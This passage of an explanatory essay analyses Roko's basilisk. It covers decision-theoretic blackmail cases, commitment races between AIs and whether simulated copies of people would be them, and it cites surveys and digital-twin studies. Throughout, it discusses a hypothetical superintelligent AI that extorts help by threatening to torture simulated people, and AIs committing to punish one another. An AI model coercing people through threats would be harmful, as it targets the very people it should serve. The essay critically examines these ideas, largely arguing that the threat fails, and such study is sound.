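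At the opposite extreme, a program receives the same belief whatever its opponent's code is. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such a program is in effect picking a move in the ordinary game, where defecting is always better. This corresponds to *q*₁ − *q*₀ being zero. Even if the belief is very alarming, it doesn't depend on the opponent's code, so the opponent has no reason to take it into account.

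### Whether a rough model is enough

Horosphere replied that a short argument about punishment can stand in for the AI's full code. Critch's preference for arguments over simulations seems to support this, and it made the subject scarier for an anxious commenter on Raemon's post.

Defenders can also point to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which studies games where two programs can cooperate without seeing each other's code. Each program receives only a single number for how different the two are. If one number is enough, it seems unreasonable to require a human to have a complete model of a superintelligence.

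A rough model can be enough. Suppose that Bob's code is 1,000 pages long and Alice has seen only the page with the rule about punishment. Her model is very incomplete, but it came from Bob, and if his rule were different, she would have seen a different page. The similarity score also comes from the two programs actually playing. A random number in its place would be useless, even if a program responded to it, as some of the language models tested by Kundu and colleagues did.

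The short argument that Horosphere has in mind didn't come from the AI. An AI that would punish and one that is bluffing could both understand it, and a person thinking about it in 2026 would have the same thoughts whichever one was coming. To learn something about this AI, the person would need to know whether it accepts the argument's conclusion and whether anything else in its mind overrides that conclusion. Soares points out that an AI could keep a few obscure parts that change its decision, so a person who understood almost everything else about it would still be wrong about what it would do.

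Horosphere's comparison with the chess program Stockfish, whose moves we can roughly predict because it is trying to win, doesn't help the argument either. If the same rough reasoning about goals can predict the AI, it suggests that the threat is a bluff, because the AI can get people's help without carrying out the punishment.

*Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* answered that, on a logical decision theory, the AI can soundly reject the case for punishing only if the person who accepted it made a mistake. But people often make mistakes, and this one is easy to find. The argument that the AI should punish assumes that people's choices depend on whether it really would. Someone who accepts the argument without being able to tell an AI that would punish from one that is bluffing has accepted a false premise, and the AI can see that it is false.

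### What a survey of LessWrong readers found

Horosphere's main evidence that the threat works is that many people are disturbed by it. In a 2016 online survey of readers of LessWrong and related communities, 8.8 per cent of the roughly 1,600 people who answered the question said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and a further 11.8 per cent said they had, but only because they worry about everything. Of the 804 people who reported ever having worried, 711 said their longest spell lasted an hour or less. About 5 per cent of those who gave an opinion on Roko's argument thought it was correct.

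We can't infer from these figures how common the fear is among people in general, because the respondents chose to take part and many were already interested in AI risk. The figures also include people who worried for only a few seconds, since the question was whether they had *ever* felt anxious.

But even a perfect survey of this kind would only estimate how many people are afraid, and perhaps how many might help. It couldn't show that *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. About 20 per cent of respondents said they had come across the argument in Roko's post and about 20 per cent on RationalWiki, while others mentioned Reddit, the LessWrong wiki, friends or the webcomic xkcd. None of these sources had any information about what a particular future AI would do. Respondents would have given the same answers in 2016 whether a punisher, a bluffer or no superintelligence was going to be built.

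People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who worry about AI are more likely both to donate and to take the basilisk seriously, so this difference doesn't establish that believers were complying with the threat. Believers gave about 5 per cent of the money, which was roughly their share of the respondents. Even if some gave out of fear, they weren't responding to any AI's real policy.

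Horosphere feared having thought about the threat for too long to escape it. But months of worry would give the AI a reason to punish Horosphere only if they had produced a way to tell what the AI would do. Another LessWrong user told Horosphere that such a method would have to look like mathematics, or like reasoning about a specific AI design, including how the AI would model the person modelling it. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly said that understanding a decision theory, even very well, is different from being an agent that runs on it.

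Raemon suspects that people who have been badly distressed about this for more than a week are often in an anxiety loop that further reading sustains. If some version of the threat were dangerous, working out the details would make things worse, and if none is, there is nothing to work out. Raemon suggests exercise, sleep, talking with a friend a couple of times, or seeing a therapist, who wouldn't need to understand acausal trade to help with the anxiety. Raemon admits that this advice is guesswork, but reports knowing roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

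### Who might know enough later

People may not always know so little about future AIs. Researchers are trying to understand how AI systems work internally, and a developer who could verify what an unfinished AI would do might be the first human for whom *q*₁ and *q*₀ really differed. But that developer could also change the AI or refuse to finish it. Soares similarly argues that anyone who understood an AI well enough to check that it would keep a bargain could probably build one that did good things without a bargain.

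The developer's position would be worse if a rival were about to launch the same AI and couldn't be stopped. Superintelligent AIs might also be able to read each other's code. One commenter on Raemon's post agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what will happen once AIs can do this. If the target, whether a person or an AI, can see that a threat is real, it has no reason to suspect a bluff, and the AI's gain depends on whether the target is the kind that gives in.

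## Whether refusing all threats is a sound policy

Suppose that Alice can read all of Bob's code and sees that he will punish her if she keeps her money. If she would keep it anyway, Bob's rule of punishing her costs him 1 unit and never brings in the 100. Bob has no reason to adopt the rule if he can foresee this. The threat can therefore fail even against someone who knows everything about the AI, provided she wouldn't give in.

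Yudkowsky took this position in his angry reply to Roko. He thought there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people make the acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore every acausal threat, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved it. Someone who argues this way grants the defender's third premise, that the AI's policy can matter to an earlier choice, but disputes the fourth, that the AI gains by punishing.

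### What three kinds of agent do with a blackmail letter

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three agents who face unusually perceptive blackmailers. Carl follows causal decision theory, Eve follows evidential decision theory, and Fiona follows functional decision theory, a logical decision theory that the paper introduces.

In a case called mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer knows a secret that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and in the simplest version her predictions are always right.

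Carl and Eve pay because the program is already running when they get the blackmailer's letter, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows that they reason this way, which is why she targets them.

Fiona considers what would follow if her way of deciding led her to pay, and what would follow if it led her to refuse. If it led her to pay, the blackmailer would have foreseen that and started the program, and Fiona would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen that too and left her alone, and Fiona would lose nothing. She would therefore refuse, so no letter comes. Carl and Eve would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction, but Fiona gets the same protection without binding herself.

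It may seem odd to ask what Fiona should do with a letter that she will never get, but a real blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose this one takes a refuser for a payer 9 times in 10,000. Then 10,000 people like Carl and 10,000 people like Fiona would do as follows:

| | Letters they get | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Everyone refuses | 9 | $9 million | $900 |

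Fiona refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that she is one of the blackmailer's nine mistakes in 10,000 and that refusing will cost her $1 million. If the blackmailer made 11 mistakes in 10,000, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and Fiona would pay. The break-even rate is 0.1 per cent. The paper gives the rate at which she pays as 0.011 per cent, which looks like a slip for 0.11. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing only when that prevents enough threats to be worth the cost.

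Eve has a weakness that Carl doesn't share. She pays $1,000 when she gets the letter about termites, in the problem Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar case, evidential blackmail, in which paying is far more expensive. An AI that trades shares puts the chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in at 0.4 per cent, and a scandal would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the AI for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

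An evidential AI that gets this message reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it would lose only the $100 million, while refusing would mean there is one, so it would lose $150 million. It pays. But compare the average losses from the two policies before any message arrives:

- pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

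The chance of a scandal is 0.4 per cent whether or not the AI pays, so an AI that pays gives away a fortune for good news about something its payment doesn't affect.

| | Carl (causal) | Eve (evidential) | Fiona (functional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about termites or a scandal | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail, blackmailer never wrong | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

Some worries about the basilisk resemble the scandal letter. A reader might take her own reluctance to help as a sign that she lives in a world with a vengeful AI in its future. Helping wouldn't change which world she lives in, so her reluctance gives her no reason to help. The basilisk argument is closer to mechanical blackmail, because the AI's only motive for the harm is the response it hopes to get. Fiona's policy matters against an AI that reasons like Bob, but nobody needs it against an AI that reasons causally,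 since that AI has no reason to punish in any case.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A person who refused every conditional demand could never buy anything. If a baker asks $3 for a loaf and you refuse, she keeps her bread, as she would have done if you had never walked in. But a vandal who threatens to break your window unless you pay him $20 responds to your refusal by breaking a window he would otherwise have left alone, and he gains nothing by it. A threat is a plan to leave you worse off than you would otherwise have been, made only because it might change what you do. How well off you would otherwise have been is called the baseline, and whether something counts as a threat depends on it.

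Baselines can be hard to settle. Suppose a future AI tortures nobody, but gives its world of "fun and plenty" only to people who helped to build it. A benevolent AI would have given everyone a good life if it had never thought about incentives, so its plan to leave some people out is a threat. A paperclip maximiser would have given nobody anything, so a good life for its helpers is an offer, even though it treats the people who didn't help the same way the benevolent AI does.

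Torture is usually easier to classify, because it uses resources and neither of these AIs would bother with it if it couldn't influence anyone. The exception is an AI that values punishment for its own sake, such as one built to retaliate. A reputation for refusing threats doesn't protect anyone from that AI, because its punishments aren't meant to get anything from people.

A threatener could try to exploit this exception by giving itself a desire to torture, then presenting its restraint as a generous offer. To rule this out, the baseline has to be what the other party would have done, and what it would have become, if it had never expected to influence you. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing a lot about the other party's history, and two honest parties could still disagree about the answer.

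### Schwarz's objection

Some philosophers think refusing is a mistake even when something is plainly a threat. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, later explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he rejects Fiona's policy. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it quiet by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in this situation again.

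Schwarz says you would be "insane" not to pay the blackmailer. A functional decision theorist answers that if you were someone who refused, the blackmailer probably wouldn't have approached you. Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the blackmailer has approached you, so he can't see how the answer is relevant.

In the table of 10,000 people, Schwarz focuses on the nine refusers who got a letter, each of whom would have been $999,000 better off paying, while Yudkowsky and Soares focus on all 10,000, who are $100 better off on average because they refuse. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. He also grants that an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build should count the threats it will never receive. But he says the best design then depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish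 functional agents in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that unfair because it penalises a way of deciding instead of a choice, but they concede they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

Schwarz points out that people can also resist blackmail by caring about something besides the money. If a man would rather be ruined than submit, causal decision theory tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Many people have this sort of pride. Someone who would hate to help create a torturer may be able to refuse the basilisk without having an opinion on Newcomb's problem.

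A defender of the basilisk argument can agree with Schwarz about what Alice should do and still say that the threat works on her. If Alice is a causal decision theorist and is certain that Bob will punish her for refusing, she pays. If Bob is a logical decision theorist, he can profit from threatening her.

But Schwarz's example begins after the blackmailer has made her move. A person thinking about the basilisk in 2026 has received no letter. To be in the same position as the unlucky nine, she would need good reason to believe that a particular AI will punish her whatever she does to discourage it. Since the AI's motive is to get help, she would need evidence that other people give in and that the AI won't distinguish her from them. An argument that the AI *might* profit from threats doesn't provide that evidence.

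### No proof of immunity

Nobody has proved that any decision theory is safe from blackmail. Part of the difficulty is that Fiona has to work out what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Since the procedure is a piece of mathematics, this resembles asking what the world would be like if 7 + 5 were 13. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that there was no fully satisfactory way to formalise such questions, and Yudkowsky and Soares still listed the problem as open in 2017. Schwarz adds that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. Without some special rule, Fiona could "prove" both that refusing would deter the blackmailer and that it would attract her.

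Being good at cooperating doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist threats either, since the version of Alice that searches for proofs, much as FairBot does, pays Bob. But nobody has shown that an agent following a properly spelled out functional or updateless decision theory would give in to the basilisk, and Yudkowsky's equilibrium remains a plausible conjecture.

### When the threatener commits first

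If Alice can make threats useless by refusing whatever Bob does, Bob can likewise resolve to punish refusal whatever he expects Alice to do, hoping that she will notice and give in. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could tempt agents into committing much too early. He has in mind agents who look only at the consequences still open to them and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats.

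The game of Chicken is his simplest example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's commitment races, an agent is ahead if it settles its policy before it learns about the other's, and the other learns about that policy before settling on a response. Calendar time matters little, so an AI in 2090 could be ahead of a person in 2026 if she worked out what it would do before she decided how to respond.

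That is a difficulty for anyone who thinks refusal wins automatically, but the basilisk is badly placed to exploit it. To commit before people do, it would have to ignore whatever it had already learned about how they responded, and resolve to punish refusers however many there were. People would also need to have seen it make that commitment. A driver who sees a steering wheel fly out of the other car has a much stronger reason to swerve than one who has only read an essay about why the other driver might throw it out.

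Commitment races look more dangerous between powerful AIs that can inspect each other. Kokotajlo imagines two such AIs that each resolve, before they meet, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

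These definitions can conflict. Suppose two AIs are dividing $100 and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $67 and the second about $33. If each AI adopts the definition that favours it, the first insists on $67 and the second on $50. Their disagreement about baselines then leads them to fight, because each sees the other as a bully and both are committed to never giving in to bullies.

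### Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly when someone appears to be committed. His example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who has publicly sworn to keep $6 seems to leave the other a choice between $4 and nothing.

Yudkowsky's rule, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates for a $10 game, is to accept this 6 to 4 split with a probability slightly under 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would get 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, the same as for a fair offer. At slightly less than 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 and would have done better to be fair. For any demand *d* above $5, the rule is to accept with a probability a little below 5/*d*:

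| Proposer keeps | Chance that the other accepts | Proposer's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The acceptance rate depends on the size of the demand, not on when the proposer committed to it, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early. The rule also allows more deals than refusing every unfair offer. If the proposer believes that 6 to 4 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times in six. In the case of Kokotajlo's warring AIs, if the second AI thinks that $50 is a fair share for the first, it can agree to the first one's demand for $67 a little under three-quarters of the time, which is much better than certain war.

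Unlike the proposer in the ultimatum game, who has a fair claim to $5, the basilisk has no fair claim on Alice, because at the baseline she keeps her money and it leaves her alone. By the same arithmetic, she should therefore give in so rarely that the basilisk loses on average by threatening her. With Bob's numbers, this means a probability below 1 in 101, and the limit falls as the AI's possible gain rises. Since there is no honest disagreement about fairness to accommodate, she may as well never give in.

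Yudkowsky's rule doesn't settle the general problem. Some agents might stick to unfair demands even when this loses them money, perhaps because they expected more pliable opponents, and then both sides lose whenever the second player refuses. Wei Dai has said he doesn't know how to extend the rule from this one game to a whole decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't either. Later attempts have also had trouble. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist influence by committing itself before it simulated its rival. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw but still hoped the method could keep small disagreements from becoming disasters.

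### Refusing without having prepared

Most people have never vowed to refuse acausal threats, and some who read about the basilisk are frightened before they think of refusing. Horosphere worried that it is too late for these people to refuse, because the AI's model of them will show someone who understood the threat and was tempted to obey.

Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case fits this worry closely. A researcher steals a copy of an AI's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After the theft, but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

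A causal AI turns the chance down. It reasons that the researcher is studying its old code, which it can no longer change. If the old code leads him to expect payment, he will release the virus, and then the AI will want to be able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even give up $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. Someone who thinks it is too late to refuse the basilisk reasons in much the same way.

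A logical AI notices that the researcher is reading its old code only as evidence of what it will end up doing. If that code describes an agent that will think the matter over, rewrite itself and refuse, then an accurate reading predicts refusal. The AI can therefore still refuse, and the researcher will already have taken that into account.

The same goes for a person who felt terrified on Monday and gets on with her life on Friday. A model of her that stops on Monday is incomplete. An AI that wanted to know whether threatening her would work would have to model her through Friday, when it would find that she didn't help. Her fear was unpleasant but didn't benefit the AI. If she vows on Monday never to give in and then sends money on Friday, her vow hasn't made threatening her any less profitable.

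A person's policy on threats consists of what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act", so they don't need to precommit. A human who isn't a functional agent can do the same here, because refusing the basilisk takes no special act. Someone who forgets about it has refused as completely as someone who swore an oath. Even a person who once donated out of fear can still refuse by stopping, since the AI then gains nothing more from her.

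Being unable to make unbreakable vows may have some advantage. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

The defender still has one reply, because people are unreliable. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with Alice's character would give in and 98 per cent would refuse, and that an updateless AI can't tell them apart when it chooses its policy. With the invented numbers, threatening them all is worth 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1, or 1.02 units per person, so the AI would punish the 98 per cent in order to make the other 2 per cent give in. Alice's refusal wouldn't protect her, because the AI would treat her as a member of the group.

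This reply assumes that the AI can't model the people it threatens in much detail. An AI that could model Alice closely would see that threatening her in particular gains it nothing, and it could save the resources needed to punish her without losing anyone else's help. The reply also assumes that the 2 per cent would give in only to an AI that would really punish them, not to one that was bluffing.

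## Whether a simulated copy would be you

Suppose that Alice refuses to help, dies in 2060 and is cremated. When the basilisk arrives in 2090, it can't hurt her any more, so the most it can do is punish a simulated copy of her. For that to worry her in 2026, the AI must be able to rebuild her from what she leaves behind (part of the second premise), and the copy's punishment must concern her (the fifth premise). It could concern her because the copy might be Alice, or because it might be somebody else whose suffering she has as much reason to care about as her own.

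### What the AI would have to recover

The copy needs Alice's memories, character and way of reasoning, which depended on the connections between her brain cells, called synapses. A program that told her favourite jokes in her voice wouldn't be enough. In *Timeless Identity*, Yudkowsky (2008) assumes a hundred trillion synapses. If one bit, a yes or a no, were enough to describe each synapse, describing them all would take 10¹⁴ bits.

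People write down far less information than a description of their brain would contain. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 72,652 private messages that a volunteer had written over about ten years. They came to about 1.16 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at a generous 20 bits per token, that is about 23 million bits, so the description of the brain would be more than four million times as long. Somebody who filmed her whole life would leave many more bits, but most of them would describe her surroundings.

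Many different brains could therefore have produced the same records. Most of the differences wouldn't matter, since Alice's synapses change overnight and she still wakes up as Alice, so it is fairer to count only the differences she would notice. If the records leave open 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions about what she remembers and feels, such as whether she ever forgave her brother, then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ minds fit them, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the AI can't run them all to make sure it includes Alice.

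The AI could make educated guesses. If each guess had a 90 per cent chance of being right, it would get about 900 of the 1,000 answers right, but its chance of getting them all right would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. The copy would probably be a lot like Alice but differ from her in about 100 ways that mattered to her.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* bases this objection on the claim that nobody could reconstruct the missing data "without reversing entropy". Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what you can observe, and it tends to rise. If you pour one cup of coffee at 70°C and another at 90°C, both will be at room temperature the next morning, and you won't be able to work out which was hotter with a thermometer. As far as physicists know, the difference survives in the motions of air molecules and in heat radiation. But to work backwards, the AI would have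 to measure nearly all of these almost perfectly, and some of the radiation left the Earth at the speed of light, so the AI could never catch up with it.

The same goes for a brain that has burned to ash and hot gas. RationalWiki's wording is a little too strong, since geologists and detectives infer things about the past without reversing entropy. This works because different pasts leave different traces. If two possible Alices would have left the same traces, greater intelligence doesn't help the AI work out which one existed.

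A preserved brain might give the AI far more information about a person. Yudkowsky's essay ends by recommending cryonics, which means storing a dead person's brain in liquid nitrogen in the hope of one day reviving the person. He compares the brain to a hard drive, from which an expert can sometimes recover overwritten data. But he assumes that preservation works well enough for a superintelligence to tell who the person was. He also says that the best way to erase a drive is to destroy it with thermite, and cremation seems closer to that.

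According to RationalWiki, some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could copy them. Deleting old messages would make little difference, because they lack most of the information an accurate copy would need.

### Language models that imitate particular people

Researchers can already test how well they reproduce a person's outward behaviour from records. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model each transcript, and had it answer questions as that person. On a large social survey, the model's answers matched the person's 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the people were at reproducing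 their own answers. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 per cent on the same scale.

Park and colleagues also used games with real money at stake, including the prisoner's dilemma. The interviews did not significantly improve accuracy in those games. Alice's decision about whether to give in to a threat seems more like a move in one of them than an answer to a survey.

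Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model with the person on 164 new measures across 19 studies. Average accuracy was 0.748, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly different. The extra answers raised the average correlation between the models' responses and the people's only slightly, from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

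Personality is also hard to recover from what people post online. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate. For people with unusually high or low scores, the models often gave answers close to the average.

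Models do better at imitating how someone chats. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate particular people and gave them a store of memories. Participants mistook these imitations for the real person in 44 per cent of conversations, compared with 25 per cent for the best system that used prompting instead of training. Guo and colleagues had people rank replies by how likely a volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, ranked some of the imitations above the volunteer's real replies. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years chose the real replies most often.

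In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of one researcher from ten years of the researcher's messages. A judge who knew the researcher chatted with two players and had to say which was the real one. Judges picked the imitation over friends pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the researcher over the imitation in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

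The players in that game discussed a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could settle the matter by asking about an old birthday present. That restriction makes sense for a test of conversation, but an accurate copy of Alice would have to know about the present.

Several of these studies used old or small models, and newer models will probably mimic people better. But they still can't learn anything about Alice that her messages give no clue to. Even if a program fooled her friends for ten minutes, that wouldn't show that it had a mind like hers or that it could suffer.

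### Whether the copy would be Alice

Suppose the AI overcomes these difficulties, perhaps because Alice decides against cremation and arranges for a company to preserve her brain. The copy might still not be her. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. A copy could be exactly like Alice in the same sense, and philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, would make it Alice. The main theories have different implications for three kinds of copy:

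| Theory | One copy, with many gaps filled by guesses | One accurate copy from a preserved brain | Two equally accurate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily and animalist views | Not Alice | Not Alice | Neither is Alice |
| Psychological continuity, without branching | Probably not Alice | Alice, if copying is the right kind of cause | Neither is Alice |
| Closest continuer | Alice only if it is close enough | Probably Alice | Neither is Alice |
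| Pattern view | Not Alice | Alice | Both are Alice |

In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case much like a copy built from records. Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reprints the passage, in which a man called Charles claims memories that fit everything historians know about Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Charles can even explain facts that had puzzled them. Williams argues that this isn't enough to make Charles Fawkes, because if it could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert, and they can't both be Fawkes.

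Williams's argument suggests that a person must be something that nobody can duplicate, and the obvious candidate is a body. Pomona College's course notes *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) raise the question of whether that helps, since a body might be split into two working halves. If so, duplication is a problem for every theory.

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives a reason to think that a person stays with their body. Suppose someone tells you that tomorrow he will wipe your memories, copy another living person's into your brain, and then torture you. Williams thinks you would still be right to be afraid. If so, the person whose memories were copied need not fear the pain as his own, and Alice is in his position.

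Williams also describes such a procedure as two people apparently exchanging bodies. One of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each person has to choose beforehand, on selfish grounds, who gets which. Here it seems wise to choose the money for whoever will have your memories. Williams found the conflict between the two descriptions mysterious, so his torture case doesn't settle the question.

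*An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) defends the view that each of us is a human animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives one reason to believe it. A living animal is sitting in your chair and seems to be thinking. If you aren't that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. The most common objection is that if surgeons moved your brain into another head, animalism would normally imply that you stayed behind without it.

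An animal can't survive as a computer file, so for an animalist nothing that happens to the copy happens to Alice. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial for a similar reason. They believe that if their bodies were burnt and the ashes scattered, even God could make only a replica of them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing about personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some form of psychological continuity. On this theory, a later person is you if a chain of mental states links her to you, with the later states depending on the earlier ones in the right way. Parfit imagines a machine that destroys your brain and body while recording every cell, then sends the recording to Mars, where another machine builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut you got while shaving that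 morning. Many people would say that you had travelled to Mars, and quickly.

Then a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart that will kill him within days. He can talk to his replica on a screen. It now seems clear that they are two people, because the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

The usual solution to such cases is to add that you survive only if exactly one later person continues your mind. If the AI made one accurate copy of Alice, the copy could be her, but if it made two, neither would be. An AI that tortured a million copies of Alice to make its threat more terrible would then not be torturing Alice. It is hard to believe that a second copy could protect her. David Lewis avoided the problem by holding that if you will divide in future, two people already share your life, like two roads that run together before they fork.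 On his view, making more copies wouldn't protect Alice.

If a copy is built from records, how it got its memories also matters. Suppose the AI correctly guesses that Alice was afraid of dogs as a child, because most people with her background were. The copy's memory of that fear doesn't come from Alice's memory, since the AI would have made the same guess if she had loved dogs. Williams distinguishes between recalling something and learning it again. He allows that if someone took information out of a brain, stored it and put it back, the person might still remember. But if the AI builds the copy's memory of Alice's wedding from photographs and her sister's emails, the copy has only learned about the wedding, even if it seems to remember it.

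On this theory, the copy's new life doesn't affect whether it is Alice. Someone who falls asleep at home and wakes up in prison is still the same person, so if the copy was Alice when it woke up, it wouldn't stop being her because its life had become horrible. The date of the brain scan can matter, though. If the AI used a scan from 2040, the copy would continue the Alice of 2040. The Alice who lived on until 2060 would be like the traveller with the damaged heart, who has a double somewhere else.

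Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a later person is you if she is close enough to you and closer than anyone else is. In his example, if a few members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, had fled to Istanbul and kept meeting, they would have been the Vienna Circle unless a larger group had kept meeting in America. After Alice's death, a copy might be her because it has no competition, and it would remain her through a new life for the same reason. But it would have to be close enough to her, and there is no agreed measure of closeness. The theory also makes the copy's identity depend on events elsewhere. If Alice's children had paid for a better copy in 2070 and it was still running, the basilisk's copy in 2090 wouldn't be her.

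Yudkowsky's pattern view helps the basilisk's defender most. He argues from quantum physics that particles have no individual identity, so having the original atoms cannot make one of two identical bodies the original. If a machine duplicated Alice without harming her, he would conclude that "there are two originals". On his view, a person continues from one day to the next as a pattern of connections in the brain and the thinking that goes on there, linked by cause and effect. A copy with a terrible life would be one of Alice's futures, even if another Alice were living happily elsewhere.

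The physics counts against the idea that you are the same person because you have the same atoms, but believers in bodily continuity needn't accept that idea. Parfit describes a wooden ship that people repair for fifty years, until none of the original wood is left. It is still the same ship because it has been physically continuous throughout. An animal can likewise persist while its atoms are replaced, but this gives us no reason to think it could become a computer file.

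Yudkowsky also wants the revived person to resemble the one who died as closely as you resemble the person who went to bed last night. A copy that was wrong about 100 important things wouldn't meet that standard, so even under the theory most favourable to copies, the ones the AI could most easily make wouldn't be you.

### Caring about a copy that is not you

RationalWiki's editors think the basilisk "becomes meaningless" for anyone who doesn't identify with the copy. Such a person won't feel the copy's pain, so the AI has no incentive to inflict it. They suggest that the pattern view, on which the copy is you, is an arbitrary choice, and that holding it gives anyone who can copy you considerable power over you.

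Parfit's work shows why this is too quick. He argues that having a machine destroy and replicate you is "about as good as ordinary survival", whether or not the replica is you. Suppose surgeons are about to put each half of your brain into a different body. If you survive only when exactly one person continues your mind, the operation will kill you, but you could survive if the surgeons destroyed one of the halves, which hardly anyone would want. Parfit concludes that what you have reason to want is for somebody in the future to have the right psychological connections to you. If that makes the replica's happiness nearly as good as your own survival, you should fear its torture nearly as much as your own.

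Even an animalist like Olson can accept this. *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (Gurba, 2023) reports that Olson and the philosopher David Shoemaker both consider identity irrelevant to self-concern, though Gurba disagrees. Olson can therefore be certain that the copy wouldn't be Alice and still think she might have reason to fear what happens to it.

But Parfit's argument applies only as far as the copy has those connections to Alice. If the AI built the copy from her preserved brain, she might have a strong reason to care about it. If the AI built it from her emails and many guesses, few of its mental states would come from hers in the right way, so she would have little reason to care about it more than about anyone else.

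The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* takes a view far from Yudkowsky's. Its writer doesn't identify even with their own future self, and is baffled that anyone would be selfish on behalf of an imaginary clone. One commenter would be upset if someone threatened to torture the clone, but only about as much as if the threat were against anybody else. Another thinks the AI would do better to threaten friends and family.

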